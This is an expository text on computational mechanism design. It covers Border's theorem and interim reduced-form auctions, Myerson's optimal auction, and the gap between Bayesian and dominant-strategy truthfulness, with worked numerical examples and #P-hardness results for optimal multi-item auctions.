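### Deterministic mechanisms cannot use the average

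The argument for symmetry fails if the designer may not randomize, because averaging two different deterministic tables produces probabilities of ½. Daskalakis and Weinberg illustrate this with a seller who has two items and one buyer, who wants only one item and values each independently at 4 or 5 with equal probability. Pricing both items at 4 earns 4, and pricing both at 5 earns 3.75. Pricing one at 4 and the other at 5 earns 4.25 if the buyer settles ties in the seller's favour, although the items are alike. Tossing a coin to decide which item is cheaper restores the symmetry and earns the same revenue. The averaged menu offers either item for 4.50, or a random one for 4.

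A designer who must avoid lotteries therefore can't search only symmetric mechanisms. The best deterministic mechanism may treat identical agents differently, for example by always giving the painting to the same spouse, so a program that finds it must keep the full table of type profiles.

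## Bayesian truthfulness: replacing type profiles by interim probabilities

Counting agents by type helps only when many of them are alike. If twenty bidders all differ, the table still needs a cell for every type profile. Under Bayesian truthfulness (BIC) with independent types, the program can instead use averages over the other bidders' types as its variables. A bidder choosing a report doesn't know those types, so only the averages affect the choice.

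### Two numbers for each type

Take an auction for one item, in which a bidder's type is its value. For each bidder $i$ and value $v$, let $y_i(v)$ be the interim probability, meaning the chance that $i$ wins after reporting $v$, averaged over the others' types and any lottery. Let $q_i(v)$ be the average payment after the same report. A bidder with value $v$ who reports $w$ expects $v\,y_i(w)-q_i(w)$, so the seller maximizes

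$$\sum_i\sum_v P_i(v)\,q_i(v)$$

subject to

$$v\,y_i(v)-q_i(v)\;\ge\;v\,y_i(w)-q_i(w),\qquad v\,y_i(v)-q_i(v)\;\ge\;0 .$$

With 20 bidders and four types each, this program has 160 variables, 240 incentive constraints and 80 participation constraints, while the full table of type profiles has 1.1 trillion cells.

The method requires independent types. If a bidder's type is correlated with the others' types, the bidder learns something about its rivals from its own type. Its chance of winning with report $w$ then depends on its true type as well as on $w$, so one number per report is not enough. The method also fails for dominant-strategy truthfulness (DSIC), which requires truthful reporting to be best against each list of rival reports separately.

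The program still lacks a constraint, since nothing yet stops the seller from promising the item to every bidder with certainty. The interim probabilities must be feasible, meaning that some auction can produce them.

### Border's theorem

*Bayesian Optimal Auctions via Multi- to Single-agent Reduction* (Alaei, Fu and colleagues, 2012) gives a small example with one item and two agents, each equally likely to be high or low. The seller would like to serve each agent whenever it is high and never when it is low. Each agent would then win half the time, so the seller would need to hand out one item on average. But both agents are low a quarter of the time, so the seller can hand out the item at most three quarters of the time under this plan, which makes it infeasible.

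The same comparison works for any choice of types. Pick a set $S_i$ of types for each bidder, possibly empty. Then

$$\sum_i\sum_{v\in S_i}P_i(v)\,y_i(v)\;\le\;1-\prod_i\Big(1-\sum_{v\in S_i}P_i(v)\Big).$$

The left side is the chance that a bidder with one of the chosen types wins. The right side is the chance that at least one such bidder is present. Every auction satisfies the inequality, because such a bidder can win only if one is present. Steven Matthews conjectured in 1984 that, conversely, any interim probabilities that satisfy all these inequalities come from some auction. Kim Border proved this in 1991 for bidders who are alike, and later work extended it to bidders who differ.

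Suppose each of $n$ agents is high with probability 0.2, and the seller treats them alike. Choosing the high types gives $0.2n\,y_H\le1-0.8^n$, so a high agent's chance of winning is at most

$$\frac{1-0.8^n}{0.2n},$$

which is 0.9 for two agents, 0.672 for five and about 0.446 for ten. *Deterministic implementation in single-item auctions* (2025) explains what it means for such an inequality to hold with equality: whenever a bidder with a chosen type is present, one of them wins. With ten agents, a high agent therefore reaches 0.446 only if the item never goes to a low agent while a high one is present. A low agent then wins only when the other nine are low too, and even then has one chance in ten, for a total of 0.0134.

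We can now solve an auction with ten bidders without writing out its 1,024 type profiles. Let a high bidder value the item at 10 and a low bidder at 6. A low bidder pays at most $6y_L$. A high bidder could claim to be low and gain $4y_L$, so it pays at most $10y_H-4y_L$. The expected revenue is therefore at most

$$10\big[0.2(10y_H-4y_L)+0.8(6y_L)\big]=20y_H+40y_L .$$

Border's inequalities for the high types and for all types are $2y_H\le0.8926$ and $2y_H+8y_L\le1$. Adding them and multiplying by 5 gives the revenue bound $20y_H+40y_L\le9.463$. A seller who gives the item to a random high bidder, or to a random low bidder if there are no high ones, meets both inequalities with equality, so the maximum revenue is 9.463.

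When the participants are alike, all the inequalities reduce to a comparison with one curve. In *Optimal Procurement Design* (2025), a buyer chooses among $n$ sellers of differing quality. A buyer who always picks the lowest quality selects a seller at position $s$ in the quality distribution, from 0 to 1, with probability $(1-s)^{n-1}$. A rule that favours lower quality is feasible if, for every fraction of sellers counted from the bottom, their average chance of selection is no higher than the curve's average over the same fraction. For the bottom fifth, the curve's average is again $(1-0.8^n)/(0.2n)$.

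Some applications also need a lower limit on the probability that the item is allocated. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) considers an item that must go to one of the bidders whenever anybody bids. If agent $i$ bids with probability $\beta_i$ and wins with probability $p_i$ when bidding, the sum of $\beta_ip_i$ over all agents must equal the probability that somebody bids. Each smaller group of agents must still satisfy the usual inequality.

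### Finding a broken inequality

If the bidders have $D$ types in total, there are $2^D$ ways to choose the sets. For 20 bidders with four types each, $D$ is 80 and the number of inequalities is about $10^{24}$, far more than the number of cells in the table. But a solver doesn't need the full list if it can quickly find an inequality that the proposed probabilities violate, whenever there is one.

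With identical bidders, we can sort the types from most to least likely to win and test only the top type, the top two, and so on. If any set of types violates its inequality, one of these sets does too.

With different bidders, sorting by the chance of winning can miss a violation. Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg (2011), in *A Constructive Approach to Reduced-Form Auctions with Applications to Multi-Item Mechanism Design*, give this example:

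| Type | Probability | Promised chance of winning | Shaded chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1, high | 1/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| Bidder 1, low | 7/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Bidder 2, high | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bidder 2, low | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 |

The seller can't keep these promises. Bidder 2 always wins when high, which happens half the time, so bidder 1 can't win more than half the time. Yet if we add the types in order of their promised chances (1, 3/4, 5/8, 0), the set we have at each step satisfies its inequality.

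Cai and colleagues instead sort by a "shaded" chance, the promised chance multiplied by the probability that the same bidder has a type with an equal or lower promise. Bidder 2's low type has a shaded chance of $\tfrac34\times\tfrac12=\tfrac38$, which puts it behind bidder 1's high type. The second set in the new order contains the two high types. For this set, the left side is $\tfrac12+\tfrac18\times\tfrac58=\tfrac{37}{64}$ and the right side is $1-\tfrac12\times\tfrac78=\tfrac{36}{64}$, so the check finds the violation.

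To see why shading helps, suppose the seller ranks all the bidders' types in one list and gives the item to the bidder with the highest-ranked type. A type's chance of winning is the product, over the other bidders, of the chance that each ranks below it. Shading multiplies this by the chance that the type's own bidder ranks no higher, which makes it a product over all the bidders. This product falls as we move down the list, so we can use it to compare types of different bidders. Cai and colleagues prove that testing sets in shaded order finds a violation in any infeasible promise, whether or not the promise comes from a ranking. With 80 types, this takes one sort and at most 80 tests.

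Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev (2026), in *Reduced Forms*, prove a similar result for bidders who differ and whose values can lie anywhere in a range. For such bidders, Border's condition has an inequality for every combination of cutoffs, with one cutoff per bidder. They show that if higher values never have a lower chance of winning, testing the combinations along a single curve is enough. Once values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a bidder's value times its chance of winning is the same for every bidder at each point on this curve.

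Khachiyan's polynomial-time algorithm, the ellipsoid method, needs only this check to solve the program. It encloses all the permitted points in an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, and tests the centre. If the centre breaks an inequality, every permitted point lies on the other side of that inequality's boundary, so the method keeps the half containing them. If the centre is permitted, the method keeps the half with the higher objective. It then encloses the remaining half in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats. The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of variables and the length of the numbers, however many inequalities there are.

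### A smaller program that passes a token

The ellipsoid method settles the theoretical question, but Alaei and colleagues point out that people don't consider it practical. They replace the $2^D$ inequalities with a linear program that an ordinary solver can handle, based on a game in which agents pass a token:

1. The seller holds the token at the start.
2. The agents take turns in a fixed order. Each may take the token from the current holder, with a probability that depends only on the holder's type and its own.
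3. Whoever holds the token at the end gets the item.

Suppose again that two agents are each high with probability 0.2. Agent 1 always takes the token from the seller. If agent 2 is high, it always takes the token from a low agent 1 and takes it from a high agent 1 half the time. A high agent 1 then wins with probability $1-0.2\times\tfrac12=0.9$, and a high agent 2 with probability $0.8+0.2\times\tfrac12=0.9$, the highest equal probabilities that Border's theorem allows.

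The program has to find the probabilities of taking the token. The chance that one type takes the token from another is the chance that the other holds it, times the chance that the taker has this type, times the probability of taking it. The first and last factors are both unknown. As with Myerson's two traders, the program makes the product itself a variable. Let $h(s,i)$ be the chance that an agent of type $s$ is present and holds the token after agent $i$'s turn, and let $z(s,t)$ be the chance that type $t$ of agent $i$ takes it from type $s$. Then

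$$0\le z(s,t)\le h(s,i-1)\,P_i(t),\qquad h(s,i)=h(s,i-1)-\sum_t z(s,t),\qquad h(t,i)=\sum_s z(s,t).$$

After the last turn, the probability that agent $i$ has type $t$ and holds the token must equal $P_i(t)\,y_i(t)$. In the example, the probability that agent 1 is high and holds the token is 0.2 after its own turn. A high agent 2 could take the token from a high agent 1 with probability up to $0.2\times0.2=0.04$ and does so with probability 0.02. This leaves the required $0.2\times0.9=0.18$.

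The number of variables and constraints grows with the square of $D$. For 20 bidders with four types each, the token game adds about 4,000 of each. The seller can also use the solution to run the auction, since dividing $z(s,t)$ by its upper limit gives the probability of taking the token.

Alaei and colleagues also use the game to prove Border's theorem. Suppose no token game achieves the promised probabilities, and take the one that comes closest without exceeding any of them. Some types win less often than promised, and no change to the game can raise their chances without altering the chances of others. Call any such type stuck. They show that a stuck type always takes the token from a type that isn't stuck and never loses the token to one, so some stuck type wins whenever one is present. The promised probabilities require stuck types to win more often than that, which violates Border's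 inequality for the set of stuck types.

### Designing for one agent at a time

The interim probabilities also let the designer treat each agent separately. Alaei and colleagues first ask how much revenue the seller can get from one agent whose type $t$ wins with probability at most $x(t)$. They then choose these limits for all the agents together, subject to Border's inequalities, to maximize total revenue. The revenue from one agent is a concave function of its limits, because the seller can randomize between two mechanisms and earn the average. Maximizing the total is therefore a convex problem, and a linear program if each agent's problem is one.

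Each agent's problem can then include features that Myerson's theory leaves out, such as risk aversion or a private budget. Suppose a buyer can spend at most 4 and the seller wants an average payment of 2. Instead of always charging 2, the seller can charge 4 half the time and nothing otherwise. The buyer is equally well off, and buyers with smaller budgets no longer want to imitate this one because they couldn't pay the 4. The agents may also choose among versions of the service. For example, a restaurant may have a fixed number of tables but let each diner order any dish.

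If revenue from an agent is neither linear nor concave in the chance of winning, the designer needs other methods. Andreyanov and colleagues solve one application in which bidders invest before the auction to raise their own values. Every bidder with some chance of winning invests, but only one gets the item, so much of the investment is wasted. The best auction reduces this waste by shifting chances of winning towards the strongest bidder and away from the weakest.

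With $k$ identical items and at most one per agent, the right side of Border's inequality becomes the expected value of the smaller of $k$ and the number of agents whose types are in the chosen set. For ten agents, each independently of high type with probability 0.2, a second item raises the upper bound on a high agent's probability of getting an item from 0.446 to 0.758. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (2026) uses this condition in its proofs to restrict the search to allocations that a planner can carry out.

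### Several items, and a rule that can run

Cai and colleagues extend the program to several different items, for bidders whose values for the items add up. Its variables include the probability $y_{ij}(v)$ that bidder $i$ receives item $j$ when their type is $v$, where a type is the bidder's whole list of values. The seller can run a separate lottery for each item, so the probabilities are feasible exactly when those for each item satisfy Border's inequalities.

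We still can't design the mechanism separately for each item, because the incentive constraints add up over items. The earlier example of selling two items as a pair showed this.

Suppose 20 bidders compete for five items, each worth \$5 or \$10 to each bidder. There are 32 types per bidder and about $10^{30}$ type profiles. The interim program has 3,840 variables and 19,840 incentive constraints, and for each item the solver checks at most 640 of Border's inequalities. It finds the exact optimum in time polynomial in the number of items and the total number of types. A bidder's values for different items may be correlated in any way, as long as different bidders' types are independent. The number of types still limits the method, since it doubles with each extra item.

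Cai and colleagues turn the solution into an auction using the corners of the feasible region. For each item, each relevant corner corresponds to a ranking of all the bidders' types, with a cutoff below which the seller keeps the item. Any point in a $D$-dimensional feasible region is a weighted average of at most $D+1$ corners, so the seller needs at most $D+1$ rankings per item. An algorithm finds these rankings and their probabilities in polynomial time. After bidding, the seller draws one ranking for each item according to these probabilities and gives the item to the bidder whose reported type ranks highest.

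For the two agents, who are each high with probability 0.2, two rankings are enough. The first ranking is agent 1 high, agent 2 high, agent 1 low, agent 2 low, and the second swaps the agents. If each ranking is drawn half the time, a high agent wins with probability 0.9.

The seller can charge each bidder $q_i(v)$ whether or not they win, or charge only winners $q_i(v)$ divided by their chance of winning. If only winners pay in the auction with ten bidders, a high winner pays about 9.88 and a low winner pays 6. This is BIC but not DSIC, because a high bidder who knew that the other nine were low would gain 0.12 by reporting truthfully and 0.4 on average by claiming to be low.

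For one item, the seller can fix this by charging the winner the lowest value that would still have won under the randomly drawn ranking. This leaves average payments unchanged and makes telling the truth a dominant strategy. Andreyanov and colleagues prove that a mixture of deterministic DSIC rules can produce any feasible winning probabilities that never fall as a bidder's value rises. So with one item and independent values, requiring DSIC doesn't reduce the seller's maximum expected revenue.

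The program for several items relies on each bidder's values adding up across items. Suppose a bidder wants only one of two items and values each at 1. The seller could give it one of the two at random, or give it both half the time and nothing otherwise. It gets each item with probability ½ in both cases, but its expected value is 1 in the first and ½ in the second, so the interim probabilities don't determine its incentives. The designer can avoid this by never giving such a bidder more than one item. Border's inequalities for the separate items then no longer guarantee feasibility, because they allow one bidder to win both.

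### A bridge that everyone shares

Border's theorem assumes that the outcome is a prize for one agent. *Public Projects, Boolean Functions, and the Borders of Border's Theorem* (Gopalan, Nisan and Roughgarden, 2015) studies a decision that everyone shares, such as whether to build a bridge. Agent $i$ values the bridge at either 0 or a known amount $a_i$, with equal probability. Here an interim probability is the chance that the bridge is built, given one agent's report.

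Even with two agents, it takes some thought to see which probabilities are feasible. If the designer builds half the time overall, the chance of building when a given agent is high can be as high as 0.75 for both agents at once. Reaching 0.75 for both requires building whenever both are high, never when both are low, and half the time when they differ.

For many agents, the problem is #P-hard, and the proof uses the best revenue under BIC. By Myerson's theory, the best rule adds $a_i$ for each high agent, subtracts $a_i$ for each low one, and builds if the total is positive. The best expected revenue is the average of this total, with negative totals counted as zero. For three agents with $a_i$ equal to 2, 4 and 6, the totals over the eight type profiles are 12, 8, 4, 0, 0, −4, −8 and −12, so the best expected revenue is $(12+8+4)/8=3$.

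Adding a fourth agent with possible value 1 raises the revenue to 3.125. The new agent moves each total up or down by 1, and these moves cancel out except where the total was 0. Twice the increase is therefore the share of profiles in which the high agents' values have the same sum as the low agents' values, here ¼ (two of eight). An algorithm that computed the best revenue could thus count the ways to split any list of numbers into two parts with equal sums, which is #P-hard.

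Gopalan and colleagues then show that a Border-type theorem for bridges would make this revenue implausibly easy to compute. Their definition of such a theorem allows an exponentially long list of inequalities, as long as a computer can quickly recognize whether an inequality is on the list and quickly test it. Given such a list and instant answers to NP questions, the ellipsoid method could find the best revenue in polynomial time. Every problem in #P could then be solved in polynomial time with the same instant answers, which most researchers believe to be false. The same argument rules out a compact program like the one for the token game.

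The bridge result depends on values with many digits, because a table of possible totals gives the count quickly when the values are small whole numbers. Gopalan and colleagues find the same barrier even when every value is 0 or 1, in an auction where each bidder wants a particular pair of items. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes this setting as a graph with items as vertices and bidders as edges, where the seller can serve only bidders whose edges share no vertex. The barrier also applies to auctions of several items to bidders who each want only one.

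Approximate descriptions are still possible. Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg's *Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* gives a nearly optimal BIC auction for any limits on which allocations are allowed, including the requirement that a bridge serve everyone or no one. The algorithm repeatedly calls a second one that finds the allocation with the highest total value, and it still runs in time polynomial in the total number of types.

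### Many agents without payments

Conitzer and Sandholm's 2002 setting has an arbitrary set of outcomes and no payments. Under Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) with independent types, the natural variables are the probabilities of each outcome given each agent's own report. With 20 agents, four types each and four outcomes, there are only 320 variables. Expected welfare is linear in them, but an objective such as the smallest utility in the group isn't.

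The difficulty is again feasibility. In the general setting all the agents share the outcome, so the bridge is a special case with two outcomes. Gopalan and colleagues prove that even in this case, with two equally likely types per agent, deciding whether given interim probabilities are feasible is #P-hard. Feasibility doesn't depend on payments, so banning them doesn't make the problem easier.

The best expected welfare can be just as hard to compute. Suppose agent $i$ either gains $a_i$ from the bridge or loses $a_i$, with equal probability. Building the bridge whenever the gains exceed the losses gives the highest welfare for every type profile. This rule is truthful without payments, because reporting a gain can only make building more likely. Its expected welfare is the same average as the revenue above, which is 3 for the values 2, 4 and 6. Computing the best welfare in the 2002 setting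 is therefore #P-hard when types are independent and the number of agents is not fixed.

The best mechanism can still be easy to find and run, as it is here, where it is a weighted vote. But such a simple vote is optimal only because no agent wants to lie. When incentive constraints reduce welfare, as they did for the painting, the designer needs another way to find the best rule, and Myerson's formula isn't available without payments.

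The interim program does work without payments when each agent cares only about what it receives. If 20 heirs must divide five objects and their values are additive, the designer can set every payment in the multi-item program to zero and maximize welfare. But if the arbitrator may also threaten to burn the painting, and every heir would mind, the agents again share an outcome. When the only choice is between giving the painting to a museum and burning it, deciding which interim probabilities of burning are feasible is the same problem as for the bridge.

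## Dominant-strategy truthfulness: large problems proved hard

Interim probabilities are enough under Bayesian truthfulness (BIC) but not under dominant-strategy truthfulness (DSIC). Suppose two bidders compete for one item, nobody pays, and each bidder is low or high with equal probability. The first auction tosses a fair coin. The second gives the item to bidder 1 if the two reports differ and to bidder 2 if they match. In both, each bidder wins half the time whatever they report, so the two auctions are identical in the interim program. Both are BIC, but only the coin toss is DSIC. In the second auction, if bidder 1 knew that bidder 2 was high, bidder 1 could win only by reporting "low". Adding payments wouldn't make this auction DSIC, because under DSIC a higher value can never lower a bidder's chance of winning against the same rival reports.

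A DSIC mechanism therefore offers each bidder a separate menu of chances and prices for every combination of the other bidders' reports. With 20 bidders and four types each, that is about 275 billion menus per bidder. Each incentive constraint involves only one menu, but all the menus draw on the same supply. At every type profile, the chances of winning an item that bidders choose from their menus can sum to at most 1, so a more generous menu for one bidder may force the seller to make another's less generous. Nobody knows a general way to compress these constraints as the interim program does for BIC.

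### Myerson's auction for one item

With one item and independent values, the seller doesn't need to compress anything. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, found the best auction for any number of bidders. It gives each bidder a score, called the virtual value, which depends only on that bidder's own value and prior. If the possible values are $a_1<a_2<\dots$, the score of $a_k$ is

$$a_k-(a_{k+1}-a_k)\,\frac{\Pr(v>a_k)}{\Pr(v=a_k)},$$

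and the highest possible value is its own score. The subtracted term is the cost of serving a bidder at $a_k$. Bidders with higher values could claim to be at $a_k$, so the seller must charge them less.

No BIC auction can earn more than the expected score of its winner. The seller should therefore give the item to the bidder with the highest score, or keep it if every score is negative. In the earlier auction, each of ten bidders valued the item at 10 with probability 0.2 and at 6 otherwise, so the scores are 10 and $6-4\times\tfrac{0.2}{0.8}=5$. At least one high bidder is present with probability 0.893, so the best revenue is $0.893\times10+0.107\times5=9.46$, which matches the result from Border's inequalities.

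The winner pays the lowest value they could have reported and still won. Suppose bidder 1's value is uniform between 0 and 100 and bidder 2's between 0 and 200. Their scores are $2v-100$ and $2v-200$. If the values are 90 and 120, the scores are 80 and 40, so bidder 1 wins despite having the lower value, and pays 70. This bias toward the weaker bidder discourages the stronger one from understating their value. If both values are uniform between 0 and 100, the best auction is a second-price auction with a minimum price of 50. For some priors, a higher value would get a lower score, and Myerson then averages the scores over a range of values so that the score never falls as the value rises.

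Raising a bidder's value raises their own score and nobody else's, and the price doesn't depend on the winner's own bid, so the auction is DSIC. It also earns as much as any BIC auction can, which confirms that requiring DSIC does not reduce the seller's revenue. With 20 bidders and four possible values each, the seller needs only 80 scores. An error in the prior can lower revenue but gives nobody a reason to lie.

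Myerson also shows why values must be independent. Two bidders each value an item at 10 or 100, and their values match two thirds of the time. A BIC auction can collect 70, the item's entire expected value, by adding a side bet for anyone who reports 10. That bidder pays 30 if the rival reports 100 and receives 15 if the rival also reports 10. The bet averages zero for an honest bidder but costs a bidder who values the item at 100 an average of 15. An honest bidder can still pay 30 for nothing, which violates ex post individual rationality (IR). The best auction that satisfies DSIC and ex post IR charges 100 and sells only to high bidders, for a revenue of 66.67.

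### When DSIC costs the designer nothing

Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues (2013) extended the equivalence beyond auctions. If types are independent and each type is a single number that enters utility linearly, every BIC mechanism has a DSIC counterpart with the same expected utility for every type and the same expected total value. Expected revenue is the total value minus the agents' utilities, so it is also the same.

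Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, found exactly which utility functions guarantee this, whatever the number of agents, the alternatives and the independent prior. The utility of type $t$ for a result $x$ must have the form

$$u(t,x)=M(t)f(x)+m(t)+g(x),$$

so that one number, $M(t)$, captures everything about a type that affects its choices. The painting fits. Here $M$ is 2 or 100, $f$ is 1 for getting the painting and ½ for the museum, and $g$ is −10 for burning. The theorem assumes payments, though, and BIC did do better than DSIC for the couple when the arbitrator couldn't charge them. With at least three types and three results, almost every utility function lacks this form, and for each such function Whitmeyer constructs a setting where the equivalence fails.

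*On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction* (Yao, 2016) computes the revenue lost by requiring DSIC rather than BIC when two bidders value each of two items at 1 or 2, independently and with equal probability. Selling the items separately earns 3 in expectation. The best DSIC auction earns $25/8=3.125$, and the best BIC auction earns 2% more than that, $51/16=3.1875$.

The difference comes from cases where both bidders value the same item at 2 and the other at 1, which happens with probability 1/8. The seller could also sell the less popular item for an extra 1. But suppose a bidder who values both items at 2 claims to value item 1 at only 1. If the rival values only item 2 at 2, the liar gets half of each item for 1.5 and gains 0.5. If the rival values only item 1 at 2, the lie gains nothing.

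Under BIC, the bidder doesn't know which rival they face, so a discount of 0.25 against either is enough to make them report truthfully. Under DSIC, the discount must be 0.5, because against either rival one of the two lies would gain that much. A bidder who values both items at 2 meets such a rival with probability 1/4, so the discounts cost 1/16 under BIC and 1/8 under DSIC. Selling the less popular item brings in 1/8, so the seller is 1/16 better off under BIC and no better off under DSIC.

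### Identical bidders and identical items

The 2% gap is small, but DSIC can also make the best auction much harder to find. Liu, Liu and Wang, in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values*, study the most symmetric case, with $n$ additive bidders, $m$ items, and every value an independent draw from the same list of $K$ numbers. The auction must satisfy DSIC and ex post IR and may use lotteries. The input is just the list, its probabilities, and $n$ and $m$, but there are $K^{nm}$ type profiles. This is how hard it is to find the best auction:

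| | Fixed number of possible values | Growing number of possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Bidders and items fixed | polynomial | polynomial |
| Bidders fixed, items grow | polynomial | #P-hard, even with one bidder |
| Items fixed, bidders grow | polynomial | polynomial with one item, #P-hard already with two |
| Bidders and items grow | polynomial with two possible values | #P-hard |

Most of the polynomial cases follow from the full linear program, counting by class, or Myerson's auction. The #P-hardness results and the auction for two possible values are new.

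For two items and a growing number of bidders and values, the interim program finds the best BIC auction in polynomial time. So unless every #P problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, the best DSIC auction is harder to find than the best BIC one. Unlike the hardness result for three bidders and a single item, this one doesn't depend on correlated values or a ban on lotteries.

### How a shortage counts subsets

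The proof for two items starts from the counting version of the subset-sum problem, which is #P-complete. The problem is to count the subsets of a list of whole numbers that add up to a given target. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 8, the answer is 2, because {8} and {3, 5} both add up to 8.

Liu, Liu and Wang choose the prior so that some bidders want only item 1, some want only item 2, and "bundle" buyers want equal amounts of both, where an amount is a probability of getting the item. A bidder who wants one item takes an amount that depends on a number built into their type. A bundle buyer then gets whatever is left of the scarcer item and the same amount of the other.

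A simplified version shows how this counts. Suppose one opponent takes $R$ hundredths of item 1. Three other opponents have the numbers 3, 5 and 8, and each either takes that many hundredths of item 2 or stays out, with equal probability. If together they take $s$ hundredths, the bundle buyer gets

$$1-\frac{\max(R,s)}{100}$$

of each item. The eight equally likely values of $s$ are 0, 3, 5, 8, 8, 11, 13 and 16. The sum of $\max(R,s)$ over these eight cases is 77 for $R=7$, 80 for $R=8$ and 85 for $R=9$. It rises by 3 and then by 5, and the difference, 2, is the number of subsets that add up to 8. Raising $R$ from 7 to 8 matters only in the three cases where $s$ is below 8. Raising it from 8 to 9 also matters in the two cases where $s$ is exactly 8.

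So anyone who could compute the bundle buyer's expected allocation for a few values of $R$ could count the subsets. In the actual construction, the maximum revenue rises with this allocation, so one could also find the count from the revenues.

One complication in the full proof is that opponents come in many other combinations. With $n$ bidders, these contribute polynomials in $R$ of degree below $n$. Taking differences $n$ times instead of twice removes them, which requires computing the best revenue at $n+1$ values of $R$.

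The seller might also prefer a mechanism of a completely different kind. To prevent this, Liu, Liu and Wang add a very high value that occurs with tiny probability. A bidder with that value can pretend to be an ordinary one, so selling more to ordinary bidders forces the seller to charge the rare bidder less. They set the probability so that the revenue lost on the rare bidder almost cancels the revenue gained from ordinary bidders. Departing from the intended menus would lose revenue and free up only supply worth almost nothing, so every optimal mechanism uses those menus.

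For a list of $r$ numbers, the construction needs $2r+2$ bidders and $8r+6$ possible values. Liu, Liu and Wang developed this proof with OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro, which did much of the technical work. Under BIC, the argument fails because a bundle buyer's shares of the two items don't have to balance against every list of opponents.

### Two possible values: an explicit auction

If every item is worth either $a$ or a higher amount $b$, Liu, Liu and Wang give an optimal auction for any number of bidders and items. An item that somebody reports as high is easy to sell, since the seller can charge that bidder $b$. The difficulty is what to do with items that nobody reports as high. The auction uses each bidder's exclusive count, the number of items that only this bidder reports as high:

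1. Rank the bidders by exclusive count, breaking ties in a fixed order.
2. Give each item that somebody reports as high to the highest-ranked bidder who does so.
3. Give all the remaining items to the top-ranked bidder if their exclusive count reaches a minimum, and otherwise keep them.

Suppose five items are each worth \$5 or \$10 with equal probability. Bidder 1 reports A, B and C as high, bidder 2 reports C and D, and nobody reports E. The exclusive counts are 2 for bidder 1 (A and B) and 1 for bidder 2 (D). Bidder 1 therefore gets A, B, C and E, and bidder 2 gets D for \$10.

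Bidder 1 pays \$10 for C and \$20 for A, B and E, which are together worth \$25 to them. No rival reports these three as high. Their total value to bidder 1 is \$15 plus \$5 for each one that bidder 1 values highly, so only the number of high values matters, and Myerson's method works on that number as it does on a single value. Bidder 1 would still have come first with one high value, but not with none, so the price is the \$20 that the three items are worth to a bidder with one high value.

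A bidder might also report a rival's item as high to lower the rival's count. This can reduce the price by at most $b-a$ per item, but the bidder then pays $b$ for something worth $a$ to them, so the lie is never profitable.

To prove the auction optimal, Liu, Liu and Wang multiply the incentive constraints by suitable numbers and add them up, as we did for the painting. The resulting upper bound on revenue equals what this auction earns, so lotteries can't do better. For Yao's two bidders, the bound is 25/8, the same as the auction's revenue, with 3 coming from items that somebody values at 2 and ⅛ from the rest. The ⅛ arises because, with probability ¼, one item is low for both bidders and exactly one bidder values the other item highly, and the low item then adds a virtual value of ½.

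With 20 bidders and 20 items there are about $10^{120}$ type profiles, but a computer can find, in polynomial time, both the outcome for any profile and the expected revenue.

### One bidder and many items

The auction for two possible values depends on the items being alike. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2013), in *The Complexity of Optimal Mechanism Design*, proved that the problem is hard for items that differ, even with a single additive bidder whose values for the items are independent and each have two possibilities. With one bidder, DSIC and BIC are the same and no one competes for the items, so the difficulty comes from the $2^m$ types that $m$ items create.

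Even with two items, a seller may need to offer a lottery to maximize revenue. Suppose one item is worth 1 or 2 to the buyer and the other 1 or 3, with all four combinations equally likely. The best menu offers both items for 4, or the first item and a half chance of the second for 2.5. A buyer with values 2 and 1 takes the lottery, a buyer who values the second item at 3 takes both items, and the seller earns 2.625 on average. Selling the items separately earns 2.5.

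Daskalakis and colleagues proved that no algorithm can find and run an optimal auction in expected polynomial time, unless fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem in #P. Their result covers auctions of any format, including untruthful ones. They count the bidder's computation as part of running the auction, because otherwise the seller could leave the hard part to the bidder.

*On the Complexity of Optimal Lottery Pricing and Randomized Mechanisms*, by Chen, Diakonikolas and colleagues, proves a similar result for a buyer who wants only one item and has three possible values for each item. Dobzinski and colleagues' earlier hardness proof for a single bidder needed the richer OXS valuations.

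Liu, Liu and Wang show that the problem remains hard even when the items are identical, if the list of possible values can grow. Their construction begins with a tie between two prices. Suppose two items are each worth 1.5 or 2.5 with equal probability. The pair always sells at a price of 3 and sells three quarters of the time at a price of 4, so both prices give an expected revenue of 3, which is the most any mechanism can earn.

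Now let each item occasionally take one of several values close to 2. When both items do, the pair is worth slightly more or slightly less than 4, and the buyer pays 4 only if it is worth more. The better price therefore depends on how many combinations exceed 4. With $m$ items and $2m$ such values for each, there are $(2m)^m$ combinations, or about $10^{32}$ for 20 items, and counting the ones above the threshold is #P-hard. The best mechanism still sells all the items together at one of two known prices, but deciding which price is hard.

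### Hard to value and hard to construct

A designer might want to know the highest possible revenue or to construct an auction that achieves it. As before, constructing an auction means producing a fast procedure that computes the result for any type profile, rather than a full table of results.

An auction can be easy to run even when its expected revenue is hard to compute, as with the weighted vote on the bridge. So a proof that the best revenue is hard to compute doesn't show that the best auction is hard to construct.

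A long menu doesn't show that the problem is computationally hard either. Chen and colleagues describe a buyer for whom every optimal menu contains exponentially many lotteries, but a polynomial-time algorithm can still find the lottery that a buyer with any given values should get.

Liu, Liu and Wang prove that constructing an optimal auction is hard by ensuring that, in every optimal auction, the outcome for a single report reveals the answer to a hard question. With a single bidder, that report is the lowest value for every item. A buyer with these values gets everything if the lower price is best and nothing if the higher price is best. Adjusting the prior makes the lower price best exactly when the number of combinations above the threshold is at most a chosen number $c$. Each optimal auction therefore shows whether the count is at most $c$, and choosing $c$ to halve the range of possible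 counts each time finds the exact count. For 20 items this takes about 107 auctions.

The proof for two items works similarly. Two bundle buyers face a carefully chosen group of opponents, and their shares of the two items show which item is scarcer. One can again use this comparison to recover the number of subsets.

### What the hardness proofs leave open

These theorems are about computing the optimum exactly or almost exactly. With two items, computing the best DSIC revenue to within an error $e$ is #P-hard if $e$ is part of the input, so the number of correct digits required can grow with the problem. This result doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that always comes within 1% of the optimum.

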